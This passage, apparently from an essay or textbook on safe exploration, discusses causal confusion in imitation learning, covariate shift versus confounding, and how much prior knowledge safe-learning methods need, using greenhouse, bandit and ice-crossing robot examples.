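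- When the person never found the treasure, the learner that mixed the data became so pessimistic that it mostly just listened. This cost it about 51 points per episode, but Gasse and colleagues' learner took more risks at first and lost more, even though its predictions were more accurate.

The last result shows that a better model doesn't guarantee safer behaviour while the model is still imperfect. The learner's own episodes weren't safe either, because it collected them by acting at random, which often meant opening the tiger's door. The method reduces the number of experiments but doesn't make each one less harmful. Gasse and colleagues also acknowledge that finding the right hidden variable is much harder outside toy problems.

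### When an imitator learns the wrong cause

Recordings can mislead an imitator even when they include everything the expert saw. Suppose a gardener opens a greenhouse vent when the temperature rises above 25 degrees and closes it in the evening. Once a minute, the imitator sees the temperature and the vent's current position. The rule "leave the vent as it is" matches the gardener on all but two of the 1,440 minutes in a day. The rule "open the vent above 25 degrees" might match on fewer minutes, because the thermometer's readings fluctuate. An imitator that picks the rule that matches more often will leave a closed vent closed, however hot the greenhouse gets.

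A few targeted trials can correct this mistake. The two rules disagree when the greenhouse is hot and the vent is closed, which almost never happens in the recordings. The imitator can ask the gardener what to do in that situation, or briefly try each rule on a hot morning. If the imitator had ten inputs, the gardener might be relying on any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, but ten questions would be enough if each ruled out half of those remaining.

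De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied this kind of error in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) and, according to Gasse and colleagues, attributed it to confounding. Gasse and colleagues disagree, because the experts in that study had no information that the imitators lacked. Like Spencer and colleagues (2021), they attribute the error to *covariate shift*, where the imitator ends up in situations that are rare in its training data.

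In the greenhouse, covariate shift is the better diagnosis because the temperature is in the imitator's record. More recordings of the same routine would add only two informative minutes a day. If the gardener were instead responding to a smell the imitator could not detect, the confounding would be real. Answers to questions about the temperature and the vent would then be inconsistent, and the imitator would need a sensor for the smell or its own experiments.

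### Does safe learning assume what it sets out to learn?

All these methods start from some knowledge of cause and effect. A safe experiment can still reveal something nobody knew, but some prior knowledge is necessary. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this need with a problem they call Heaven or Hell, in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes them beforehand and nobody can help, no method can guarantee a good result. The theorem about curious agents rests on the same difficulty.

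But an agent can know something about causes without already knowing the effect it is trying to learn, as in Woodward's example of the drug lottery. Safe experiments need more knowledge than a lottery does, and the objection is stronger against some methods than others.

The objection is strongest against simulators, whose designers must supply the whole transition model. The agent discovers consequences of that model that may be surprising and useful, but it needs real data to learn that the model is wrong. SafeMDP also starts with a complete account of where each move leads, so the objection applies to that part of the agent's knowledge, but not to safety, which the agent learns. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover needs less prior knowledge, because it can begin with a rough map and learn which slopes it can climb.

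An agent with a mentor, by contrast, can start out ignorant as long as the mentor has the relevant knowledge. In medicine and aviation, some of that knowledge came from accidents, which the agent avoids repeating. But a mentor is little help with a question nobody has answered.

Conservative bandits can learn a lot from few assumptions. The company can measure any number of new versions of its website if it has one acceptable version and a limit on how much harm a bad version could do. Bounds computed from observation require even fewer assumptions. They hold whatever the hidden causes are, as long as pressing a button has the same effect whoever presses it, but they never show which action is better.

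If the ice thickness varies smoothly, the robot needs to know only one safe square and the fastest rate at which thickness can change between neighboring squares. It may then learn the thickness of thousands of squares on a pond of 10,000. Measurements can show that the assumed rate is too low, but they can't prove that it is high enough everywhere. For example, the robot might fall into a narrow hole melted by a warm spring even though every earlier measurement agreed with the assumed rate.

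The designers can protect the robot by assuming that the ice thickness can change faster with distance. If they assumed 4 cm per metre instead of 2, the robot could treat only 1.25 metres of ice as safe after its first measurement, instead of 2.5, so it would need more measurements and would probably have to stop sooner. If they assumed that the thickness could change by any amount from one step to the next, the robot could not safely move at all.
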